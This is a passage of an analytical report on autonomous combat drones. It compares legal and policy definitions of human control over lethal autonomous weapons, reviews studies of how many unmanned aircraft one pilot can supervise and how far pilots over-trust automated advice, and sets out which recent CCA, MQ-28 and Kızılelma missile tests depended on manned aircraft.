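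Diplomats in Geneva have worked on the same problem in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft it revised repeatedly. The version of 18 December 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The description still applies if an operator sets the parameters of the target, which covers the radar box almost exactly. Article 36 had warned that "integrated" alone might imply a single physical unit, and adding "functionally" makes it easier to treat a scout and a shooter as one weapon.

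The December text would ban autonomous weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Otherwise it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The pilot limited the first three but not the number of attacks, since "any radar" could mean one radar or nine. She could fix that by adding "no more than two". The group also wants people to be able to deactivate the weapon in good time, the weapon to deactivate itself, or both. An aircraft that stops searching for targets after twenty minutes arguably satisfies this even if its pilot can't contact it.

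UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version of the text, from 5 June 2026, and a final report. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, about eleven weeks before governments agreed to start developing international rules. The wording on control was still changing that week. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the diplomats to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The adjective matters because software can also control an aircraft. Another United Nations transcript records that Greece preferred the older wording but could accept "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In a third United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

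China's definition is the narrowest. In 2018 its diplomats listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, and in 2022 they used the same features to describe an "unacceptable" one. The weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be stopped once it starts, attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed human expectations. Hepworth and colleagues call the 2018 criteria technologically and logically implausible.

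The pilot's aircraft can be lethal, but it looks for only one type of radar, stops after twenty minutes and can be called off, so it falls well short of this list's definition of "unacceptable". China could support a ban on weapons with all five features without giving up anything the PLA is known to be planning. China's diplomats also described an "acceptable" class of weapon, which people always control and can suspend at any time. A drone that hunts radars without a communications link belongs to neither class, and neither do most of the other difficult cases.

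### Orders given beforehand

Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" is the wrong word for what commanders do. They take meaningful human control to mean close supervision by someone who can intervene directly, and they see little point in building an autonomous aircraft and then supervising it that closely. They also cite jamming and the loss of speed as objections to such supervision.

Their alternative is "meaningful human command". It comes from mission command, a practice rooted in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine under meaningful human command would act freely within such limits. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, proposed more specific advance control directives, which would set out in detail what a machine may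 do in a range of situations. She modelled them on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak.

The order to attack any radar in the box is quite close to a directive in Devitt's sense. It is less like mission command, because "this type, this area, twenty minutes" leaves out the purpose. Suppose the pilot wanted the radars gone so that bombers could pass at noon, and headquarters then cancelled the raid. A human wingman who heard this would probably ask whether to go on, but the aircraft would keep looking for radars to attack unless somebody had linked its orders to the raid.

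A table in the paper, based on earlier work by Bunker, compares the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and shows how much might not carry over. Machines do well on competence and accepting risk. The table lists "Yes and No" for understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative, and "No" for mutual trust. Delegation under mission command, as under the US Navy's command by negation, depends largely on trust and shared understanding, so the analogy is weakest on the qualities that delegation most needs. More capable software might improve the "Yes and No" results, but mutual trust is harder to imagine. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that a commander can have confidence in the machine instead.

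Madison and colleagues reach a similar position from army practice. They write mainly about AI that helps commanders plan, but their account of control also applies to armed aircraft. Generals do not approve every shot that a platoon fires. Commanders have what they call acceptable though not absolute control, which they establish mostly before the fighting starts. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates repeat the mission and its purpose in their own words so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back briefing, they explain their plan, including routes, timings and risks. Exercises show whether the staff can do the work, and military lawyers check the rules of engagement.

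The paper's historical examples support this emphasis. In 2003, at Nasiriyah in Iraq, an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit by mistake after units had relied on the radio without briefing each other face to face. In 2015, American forces failed to identify their target properly and bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. People made the final decision to fire in both cases, which shows that having a person at the last step does not guarantee a correct decision when earlier steps have gone wrong.

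An unmanned aircraft can't give a full back briefing, because it could repeat the order perfectly and still misapply it. The nearest equivalent might be a rehearsal in which the software runs on recordings from the area and displays everything it would have attacked. A pilot and a lawyer could then shrink the box or exclude the edge nearest the airport. This would catch the mistakes the software makes on those recordings, whereas a subordinate who explains a plan in person can also reveal a mistake that nobody thought to test for.

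### When the link fails

The verdicts separate further if the pilot loses contact with the aircraft five minutes into the mission, six minutes before it finds the radar.

| Definition | Link works, ten seconds to cancel | Link fails before the aircraft finds the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if the reviewers accepted hunting without a link |
| Meaningful human control (four elements) | Doubtful, because ten seconds is so short | Fails |
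| Tracking and tracing | Passes if the pilot or the software would react to facts such as a clinic nearby | Passes only if the software would |
| ICRC limits | Acceptable away from civilians, with a longer warning | Fails for lack of supervision |
| China's two classes | Acceptable if it complies with the law | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| UN text of December 2025 | Acceptable with a cap on the number of attacks | Possibly the same, because the aircraft stops by itself |
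| Meaningful human command | Acceptable if the order reflects the commander's purpose | The same |

Most of the disagreement is about when people must exercise control. If they must be able to do so during the attack, they lose control when the communications link breaks, but if they can do so in advance, the link matters much less than the quality of the order. The diplomats in Geneva knew this was unresolved. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists the questions their group's chair asked them, including whether people can in some situations exercise control more indirectly, before the weapon selects its target.

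The definitions can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose the pilot approves a strike on one radar after a two-second glance at a blurred picture. Under the directive this is a semi-autonomous attack, and the weapon needs no senior review if it has no other mode. Now suppose she spends an hour before takeoff studying a box in the desert, excludes its only road, and lets the aircraft hunt there for twenty minutes. The directive then treats the aircraft as an autonomous weapon, which three officials must approve. Someone who cares about tracking would probably prefer the second attack, though, because the pilot knew much more about what she was authorising.

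The definition of control affects whether an armed drone is only an extension of its crew. If control means command, an aircraft that hunts for targets without a data link still extends its commander's will, much as a patrol does. It doesn't if control requires the power to intervene during the attack, because nobody had that power for fifteen minutes of the mission.

### Whether "appropriate" can cover anything

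Critics complain that flexible wording lets officials approve almost anything. The example could be stretched to a box of 300 kilometres by 200, a hundred times the area, with twenty hours instead of twenty minutes and "any armoured vehicle" instead of "this type of radar". Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon would stay in the same category, and the same officials would ask the same questions about it. They might well refuse to approve it, but the directive sets no maximum area or duration that would require them to. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

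Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) saw the last revision of the Pentagon's directive as an aid to developers. The Pentagon lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, added a flowchart and created a working group, but imposed no major new limits. The changes made a vague process one that an office could complete, which is good administration and also makes approval easier to get.

The UN text has drawn similar criticism. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the diplomats had written duties to keep control without making clear that weapons that inherently lack it are unlawful. The diplomats had also deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. A state that disliked the remaining duties could say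 its context called for very little control.

The usual reply is that control has to vary with the target, the place and the duration. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that they had deliberately left the word "appropriate" vague for this reason. The Phalanx may have only seconds to stop a missile, while an attack on a parked truck in a town doesn't require that speed.

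A vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in twenty minutes, which is the full width of the pilot's box. In that time, a column of refugees that was outside the box when she drew it could reach the middle. With a two-minute limit, it could move only two kilometres. At sea, far from shipping lanes, even a one-hour limit might be safe enough.

The size of the search box matters in much the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that the box contains 500 other transmitters and the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for the radar. About one mission in twenty would then produce a wrong match. A box a hundred times larger, over similar country, would produce an average of five wrong matches per mission if the aircraft had time to search it all. The same software could be tolerable in the small box but reckless to use in the large one, so a single rule for both would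 be either too strict or too loose.

This is a good argument for setting different limits for different missions, but not for leaving them unstated. The UN group's December text at least names the limits somebody has to set: types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. The Senate committee's records of target data and logic would let an investigator compare those limits with what the weapon did. Unless commanders have to write the limits down before each mission and defend them afterwards, "appropriate" could come to mean whatever somebody approved.

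A rule that a person must approve each target would be much harder to interpret loosely. But it would also forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode, and a pilot could comply by pressing a button without looking.

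## Whether one person can supervise several combat aircraft

If unmanned aircraft are to count as an extension of their crew, the crew needs enough time and attention to direct them. A pilot with four aircraft waiting for a decision at once may approve an attack without looking, even if she is not careless. The US Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). The F-22 pilot in the October test directed one unmanned aircraft.

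### Fan-out

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of unmanned vehicles that one person can control effectively. The simplest estimate uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to work out what the machine needs and give it an order.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

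Suppose each aircraft can go 120 seconds without attention, and the pilot takes 30 seconds to deal with it each time. After dealing with one aircraft, she has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to deal with four others. The fan-out, or the number of aircraft she can supervise, is therefore 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

With five aircraft, though, she would be busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. This pilot would be busy 80 per cent of the time with four aircraft and 60 per cent with three, so three is probably a more realistic limit even if nothing goes wrong.

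The formula also assumes that an aircraft gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time. An aircraft may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. With an average wait of 30 seconds, the formula gives 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1, or three aircraft.

They offer this as an upper limit for an operator who has no other job. A fighter pilot also has to fly her own aircraft and may have to dodge missiles. The last two rows below are a rough guess at how these tasks change the estimate.

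| Situation | Neglect time (seconds) | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at a desk, no waiting | 120 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Operator at a desk, some waiting | 120 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Pilot who gives half her attention to her own aircraft | 120 | 60 | 30 | 2.3 |
| The same pilot under fire, when plans go out of date sooner | 45 | 60 | 30 | 1.5 |

Even the last row may be too optimistic, because a pilot evading a missile might ignore the drones completely for a minute. Demands in combat also tend to arrive together, which averages don't show. A newly discovered missile battery threatens every aircraft in the formation at once, including hers.

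More fundamentally, the formula leaves out the quality of her decisions. An aircraft flying steadily towards the wrong target is performing acceptably by most measures, so the formula would count it as one she can safely neglect.

However, the formula treats each aircraft as independent. If the aircraft can divide a task among themselves, as in the auction for parts of a valley, the pilot can give one order to a group. She might then manage eight aircraft as two groups of four, but she would know less about what each aircraft was doing.

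### Four drones and a desk

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated armed drones in an attack on enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves. The operator changed their routes when new threats appeared, made sure they reached each target on time, and answered questions from an imaginary superior. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

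The researchers gave three people each one of four versions of the software:

- a text table of the drones' schedules
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods and suggested changes
- a timeline with drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Operators failing to notice problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. They forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it.

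These operators had lost what psychologists call situational awareness, which is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People lose it when they have too much to do, but also when they have too little, because they get bored or assume the machine is working properly.

In the harder session, the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. Reductions of that size would cut the desk operator's five aircraft to about three at best and fewer than two at worst. The reduction was 36 per cent even with the version that put the operator on the loop, firing unless somebody vetoed it. Users of the version that suggested changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they stopped keeping track of the drones.

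Each version had only three participants, none of whom had operated real drones, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real strike would. The exact percentages therefore mean little for a CCA. The finding that operators mostly failed to notice problems, rather than being too busy to fix them, seems more likely to apply to a CCA, and a faster computer wouldn't necessarily fix that.

The best evidence that one person can supervise several aircraft comes from civil drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) studied pilots who each oversaw several highly autonomous delivery drones made by the company Wing. In hour-long trials that included bad weather and encounters with crewed aircraft, the pilots reported good to very good situational awareness. The evaluation concludes that its results "debunk" the theory that adding drones harms a pilot's performance.

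In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots used a mixed-reality headset to view a three-dimensional model of a building inspection with up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots maintained their awareness with 5 to 10 drones, but with more than that, they increasingly just reacted to alerts.

Both results are still well above the fan-out of three in the example, probably because the work is different. Wing's pilots spent most of their viewing time on a display of the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and enemy fighters don't broadcast theirs. A delivery drone in difficulty can also usually return to base, and delivery work never requires telling a radar truck from a bus.

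### Checking the machine's advice

Identifying targets raises a different problem, over-reliance on automation. People accept what software tells them despite evidence that should make them doubt it, or they stop looking for such evidence. Over-reliance can easily pass for efficient teamwork because, until the software makes a wrong recommendation, a pilot who instantly accepts every recommendation looks the same as one who checks them all.

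For *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) ran an experiment in which some of the software's recommendations were deliberately wrong. They work for CAE, which sells simulators and training. Their 28 participants, half of them experienced military pilots and half people with almost no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. In each of four missions, they had to decide which of five contacts were real targets and which were decoys. The software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and the participants had orders to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against each drone's own data.

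Participants rated their trust at an average of 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.4 where it was bad or started badly. They also followed bad advice less often. But they identified contacts significantly less accurately in missions with bad advice, so their checking did not make up for the software's mistakes.

First impressions strongly affected trust. In one mission the software was right about the first three contacts and wrong about the last two, but trust didn't change significantly after the errors. People had little time to adjust to two errors late in a 15-minute mission, so this is weak evidence about a longer war. Still, operators could easily trust a drone too much on a hard target after it has been right about three easy ones.

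The study provides less evidence about workload. In some missions, participants also had to avoid hostile boats, but this extra task had little clear effect on performance. Scielzo and Lin suspect that avoiding the boats wasn't demanding enough. If so, the experiment doesn't show that a pilot can manage four CCAs while under fire.

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes a French experiment in which the flying was harder. Forty young military aircrew followed the terrain at low altitude for 15 minutes in a virtual cockpit. Every 90 seconds, they saw a picture supposedly from a drone, with a short statement about where the target was relative to a landmark. They had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half of the statements were.

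They got about half of them wrong. A coin would have done as well.

Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes practising the task at an ordinary computer. When everyone flew again the next day, the trained group made errors 25 per cent of the time and the untrained group 43 per cent. The trained group also answered faster, averaging 6.0 seconds against 7.5. The improvement suggests that some of the problem is lack of practice. But if a trained pilot received 100 proposals, half of them wrong, and her errors fell evenly on the right and wrong ones, she would still accept 12 or 13 of the 50 wrong proposals.

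Real drones should be wrong much less than half the time, which would reduce the number of bad attacks but also give pilots less practice at saying no. The task also involved only judging directions and positions. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a decoy or an ambulance could be harder or easier. In the radar box, though, the pilot also had ten seconds to cancel the attack.

Experienced pilots can distinguish unreliable machines from reliable ones when the faults are visible. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which 13 fighter pilots each monitored four simulated CCAs for errors and chose one to make a strike. In four of the six scenarios, one CCA was unreliable. This added to the pilots' workload but didn't significantly reduce their trust in the other three. Pilots can probably spot an aircraft behaving oddly more easily than they can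 spot an incorrect confidence score.

### DARPA's measurements of trust

Trust directly affects how many aircraft one pilot can supervise. A pilot who trusts an aircraft too little will keep checking it and have less time for the others, but with too much trust, the pilot may not notice when it fails. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to measure trust during flight. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes the programme, which aimed to let software do the dogfighting so that one pilot could direct several aircraft.

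Pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while sensors recorded their physical responses, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The software chose the control inputs and a safety pilot in the front seat made them, as TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* explains. Meanwhile, the pilot under study worked on larger battle-management tasks.

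In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested nine pilots in nine short live-flight scenarios. They measured how often the pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they looked up from their other task to check on it, and their mental workload. Together these gave a running indication of trust that agreed with the pilots' reports on traditional measures. The researchers could not yet tell whether the trust was appropriate, because a pilot who rarely checks may have correctly judged the machine to be reliable or may have stopped paying attention.

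In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With it, pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The increase in trust is a benefit only if the autonomy was reliable enough to justify it.

Software later flew a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in dogfights, and according to Edwards Air Force Base the safety pilots never had to switch it off. This is strong evidence that the software could fly safely under test conditions, but it doesn't show whether pilots would notice a failure, because there was none to notice. Each of DARPA's pilots was also monitoring only the aircraft they were sitting in, which gave them every reason to notice a bad turn, and a pilot would more easily forget a wingman 60 kilometres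 away.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. SpaceNews reports that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and that a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 the following week, killing its pilot.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The failure occurred with humans in the loop, since the crew made the decision to fire.

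The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This was sensible preparation for a heavy missile attack, when a crew might have no time to question the software. But in 30 days of major combat, Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported as many false missiles as real ones.

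Crews also had little other information to rely on. MIT Technology Review, quoting the board, reports that the system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking coalition flights. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

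The board recommended giving people more control. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes similar advice from the Army Research Laboratory, which wanted both effective operator control and more expert crews. Expertise matters at least as much as control, because a crew with a wrong classification, no picture of the aircraft and one minute to decide could not have done much with more authority. A crew that had simply learned to doubt the software might have held fire against a real missile.

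*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on how the armed forces buy and develop software. This seems fair to the Patriot crews, who chose neither the displays nor the training. CNAS describes the causes of the shootdowns as a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* also examines the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, after which the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators.

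A CCA pilot would have some advantages over those crews, such as a camera picture and more modern data links. However, a Patriot crew has several people, sits on the ground and supervises a single battery. If such a crew can lose track of the situation, a pilot who has to fly her own fighter while supervising four other aircraft is unlikely to be a better check on the software.

### Cropsey's warning

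On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. Trevithick reports that Cropsey first described operators in general as already overwhelmed by a "massive cognitive load", then turned to the CCA. Cropsey said a pilot will receive data from every available sensor and then have to decide "where to point, what to shoot", and that the Air Force has more work to do unless that decision is largely intuitive.

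Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, gave a similar warning in 2022, arguing that pilots must be able to direct their drones without being overwhelmed (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Cropsey's warning is more telling because it came four years later, when two CCA designs were already in production, and from an official whose office buys the aircraft. He has little reason to exaggerate a problem with his own programme, though one might discount his warning slightly because he gave it at a simulation conference, a good place to ask for better interfaces and more simulation.

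Cropsey compared the interface he wants to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. A phone is simple because its designers hide some choices from the user. A targeting display might hide choices about which contacts to show and how much uncertainty to indicate. The French aircrew already had a very simple interface, with two possible answers, but it didn't make the judgement behind the answer any simpler.

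### Ways to relieve the pilot

The most common proposal is to give the aircraft higher-level commands. A pilot who says "search that valley" has less to do than one who chooses each turn, and the aircraft can go longer without her attention. The benefit shrinks if she then needs longer to catch up. Suppose neglect time doubles from 120 to 240 seconds, but each round of attention also doubles, from 30 to 60 seconds. The fan-out stays at five, since 240 ÷ 60 + 1 equals 120 ÷ 30 + 1.

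A pilot who orders CCAs to search a valley delegates only the flying, but if she ordered them to destroy its air defences, she would also delegate the choice of targets. As long as she has to approve each shot, though, her approvals become the bottleneck. If eight CCAs carry two missiles each, she may have 16 attacks to approve, which would take eight minutes of her undivided attention at 30 seconds each. If she can spare only two minutes, she has 7.5 seconds per attack, about as long as the French aircrew took when they did no better than chance.

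Better displays can restore control without moving the decision elsewhere if they show the pilot what she would otherwise miss. Two promising examples are the attention system that Smith and Schnell tested and the F-16 simulator's option to see the data from each drone that underlies the confidence score. But that option only helps a pilot who has time to use it. A display meant to help can also draw attention to the wrong thing, as it did for the volunteers who became absorbed in their schedules.

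Samso Pericon (2026), in *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, proposes displays that adapt to the pilot's brain activity, gaze and other signs of overload. The design has not been tested in an experiment, and Samso Pericon acknowledges risks, including that an enemy could manipulate the readings to change what the pilot sees. The proposal rules out using such data to authorise an attack, but the software would still choose which information to withhold from an overloaded pilot when she is least able to object.

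The simplest answer is to add a second crew member, because this adds human attention without taking any decisions away from people. One person could fly and fight while the other directed the drones. That would raise the estimate in the table from 2.3 back to 3, and the number might fall less under fire. Apache crews already divide their work between two seats, but the F-22 and F-35, two of the aircraft the Air Force wants to use to control CCAs, have only one. A second crew member also puts another person at risk, which unmanned aircraft were built partly to avoid.

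The second person could instead sit in a different aircraft. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a test by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and the University of Iowa in which a "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s under AI control. The L-29s worked together to defeat two mock enemies. A battle manager who isn't in the fight can give the drones steadier attention than a pilot who is. But the test used only two drones, and the software still worked out how to make the attacks.

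The US services also want operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another during a mission. A pilot who comes under attack could then hand her two drones to an operator in less danger. The new controller would have to work out what the drones were doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell recognised that switching creates this extra work but found no reliable way to measure it. The handover would also need a working link when the enemy has strong reason to jam it. If it succeeded, a person would still control the drones, but it would no longer be the pilot flying beside them.

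## How far the unmanned aircraft in testing depend on manned ones

The American services want operators to be able to hand drones to one another during a mission, which implies that a drone needs a controller but not any particular manned aircraft. If a drone is an extension of a manned fighter, it should lose most of its usefulness when the fighter leaves. Recent flight tests provide some evidence, although test teams designed most of them to show that a system works, not to find out what happens after the fighter leaves.

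The crew of a manned aircraft can assign a drone its tasks, tell it where the target is, or authorize it to fire, and the aircraft can relay radio signals between the drone and people elsewhere. A drone might need only one of these kinds of help. It might instead need a person but not a manned aircraft.

### Tasks from the cockpit

The clearest case of a fighter giving a CCA its tasks is the F-22 flight of October 2026. 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, reports that the F-22 and the YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air. The pilot then sent the drone updated mission plans over a tactical data link, and the drone's software turned the orders into manoeuvres and flew them. D'Urso notes that the aircraft really flew but the combat tasks were simulated.

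Since the plans were updates, the YFQ-44A presumably already had a plan on board. If the F-22 had turned back, the YFQ-44A could probably have continued with that plan or flown home. The flight therefore shows that a fighter pilot can redirect a CCA, which is useful when the situation changes, but it doesn't show that the CCA needed a fighter pilot.

Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 over Nevada a year earlier. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, the tablet worked with a computing module that makes it easier to add new software to the F-22. Army Recognition reports that the orders in a test from Edwards ranged from waypoints to a combat air patrol (circling in an area, ready to intercept) and a sequence for engaging an airborne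 threat. The software has little to work out when given a waypoint, but it does most of the flying during a patrol.

In these flights, the F-22 mainly provided a tablet, a computer, a radio and somebody to use them, all of which a ground station also has. In February 2026, Military Times (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had carried out commands for more than four hours under the control of an operator on the ground. The article reasonably presents this as progress towards teaming with fighters, but it is equally good evidence that the aircraft can take its tasks from somewhere other than a fighter.

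CCAs also flew beside manned fighters in the summer of 2026, but D'Urso reports that the fighters did not control them. Photographs of those formations are weak evidence of teaming, as are China's pictures of the GJ-11 beside a J-20.

CCAs also do not need a manned leader to coordinate with one another. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) dates the first formation flight by several CCAs to 26 October. Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI, flew the aircraft. Stassis reports that it also flew tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Somebody still had to tell the group what to practise, but the software did the work that a human wingman does by watching the leader and remembering the briefing.

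### Two missiles and a digital target

The Air Force has announced two missile launches by CCAs. The YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 from a rail under its wing in July 2026. In November, the YFQ-42A launched one from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

A missile hanging under a wing reflects radar. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, argues that carrying missiles in an internal bay could let the YFQ-42A survive at the front of a fight. If so, commanders will want to send it farther ahead of the manned fighters, which will then have more trouble staying in contact with it.

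Before the November shot, the YFQ-42A carried inert weapons so that testers could check its handling, its data link with the missile, and whether it executed "operator commands" precisely. The system therefore included an operator, but Rogoway doesn't say who authorised the launch, or whether that person was in an aircraft or on the ground. The Air Force stressed "human oversight" after the July shot, but that could have come from a fighter pilot, a ground operator or a test director with an abort switch. The two firings are consistent with a rule that a person must give a CCA permission to fire, but they are not evidence that the person must be in a fighter.

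Both missiles flew towards digital targets, which are adequate for testing whether a missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and receives the right data. They can't show whether the drone would have found a real aircraft that was trying to hide, or recognized an airliner. Two launches are also a tiny sample. Even if half of all launches failed, two in a row would succeed a quarter of the time. The Air Force has a much better reason to expect success, which is that the AIM-120 is an old and well-tested missile, but most of the experience with it comes from aircraft with a pilot who checked the target.

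### The Australian and Turkish shots

Rogoway mentions that Turkey and Australia had already carried out "similar" firings with their own CCA-like drones. Those firings were harder in one respect, because each missile hit a real jet-powered target drone.

Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone first for the Royal Australian Air Force. In December 2025, an MQ-28, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft took off from separate places for a test at the Woomera range. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28. The F/A-18F, flying in formation with the drone, found and tracked the target with its own sensor and shared the target's position with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into a firing position, waited for permission from aboard the E-7A, and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile.

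The MQ-28 in this test is the best example in testing of an unmanned aircraft as an extension of manned ones, since it got its task, target and permission from them. The decision came from someone at a console in an aircraft much like an airliner, however, not from the fighter. Boeing also set out to demonstrate a team of three, so the MQ-28's use of the fighter's sensor doesn't show that it could not have done the task with a sensor of its own.

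The MQ-28 has since flown with an F-15EX, an American fighter, during the Valiant Shield exercise in the Pacific. D'Urso (2026) adds in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that the drone took part in a trial of a forward arming and refuelling point, a small temporary base where ground crews prepare aircraft for another mission. A drone at such a base might operate for days without a fighter, but it would still need people to load its missiles.

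Turkey's Kızılelma, an unmanned jet built by Baykar, depended less on other aircraft. In November 2025 it used its own radar to detect a target over the Black Sea, then shot the target down with a Turkish radar-guided missile. Turkish F-16s flew alongside, but the Kızılelma did not need their sensors. Baykar's crews control it from a ground station, so permission to fire presumably came from there, though the publicity focused on the radar and missile.

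Baykar also designed the Kızılelma to fly from the *Anadolu*, an assault ship that Turkey had meant to equip with F-35Bs until the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019. There it would substitute for manned fighters that Turkey couldn't buy. Turkey also plans for manned and unmanned fighters to work together, including its new Kaan fighter and the Anka-3, a stealthier drone that can also be controlled from a ground station. But it is not waiting for a manned partner before it uses these drones.

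| Test | Who gave the task | What located the target | Who permitted the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A with an F-22, October 2026 | The F-22 pilot | Nothing, because the combat was simulated | Nobody fired a missile |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Not identified | The target was digital | A person, not identified |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | An operator, not identified | The target was digital | Not identified |
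| MQ-28 missile shot, December 2025 | An operator in the E-7A | The F/A-18F's sensor | The E-7A |
| Kızılelma missile shot, November 2025 | A crew on the ground | The drone's own radar | Probably the crew on the ground |

The Kızılelma is the strongest evidence against a general dependence on manned aircraft for sensing. There is no similar evidence against dependence on people for permission to fire. This lack of evidence is partly a result of policy, since a programme would have to justify letting a drone shoot without anyone's approval, and it doesn't show that the drones would be unable to fire without a person.

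### The X-62A against a manned F-16

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used in its work on trust, gives a better idea of what software can do when no pilot directs it. In September 2023 it flew against a manned F-16 over Edwards, with safety pilots on board but software choosing the turns. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with the two aircraft approaching nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so a pilot in another cockpit could not have steered the X-62A usefully.

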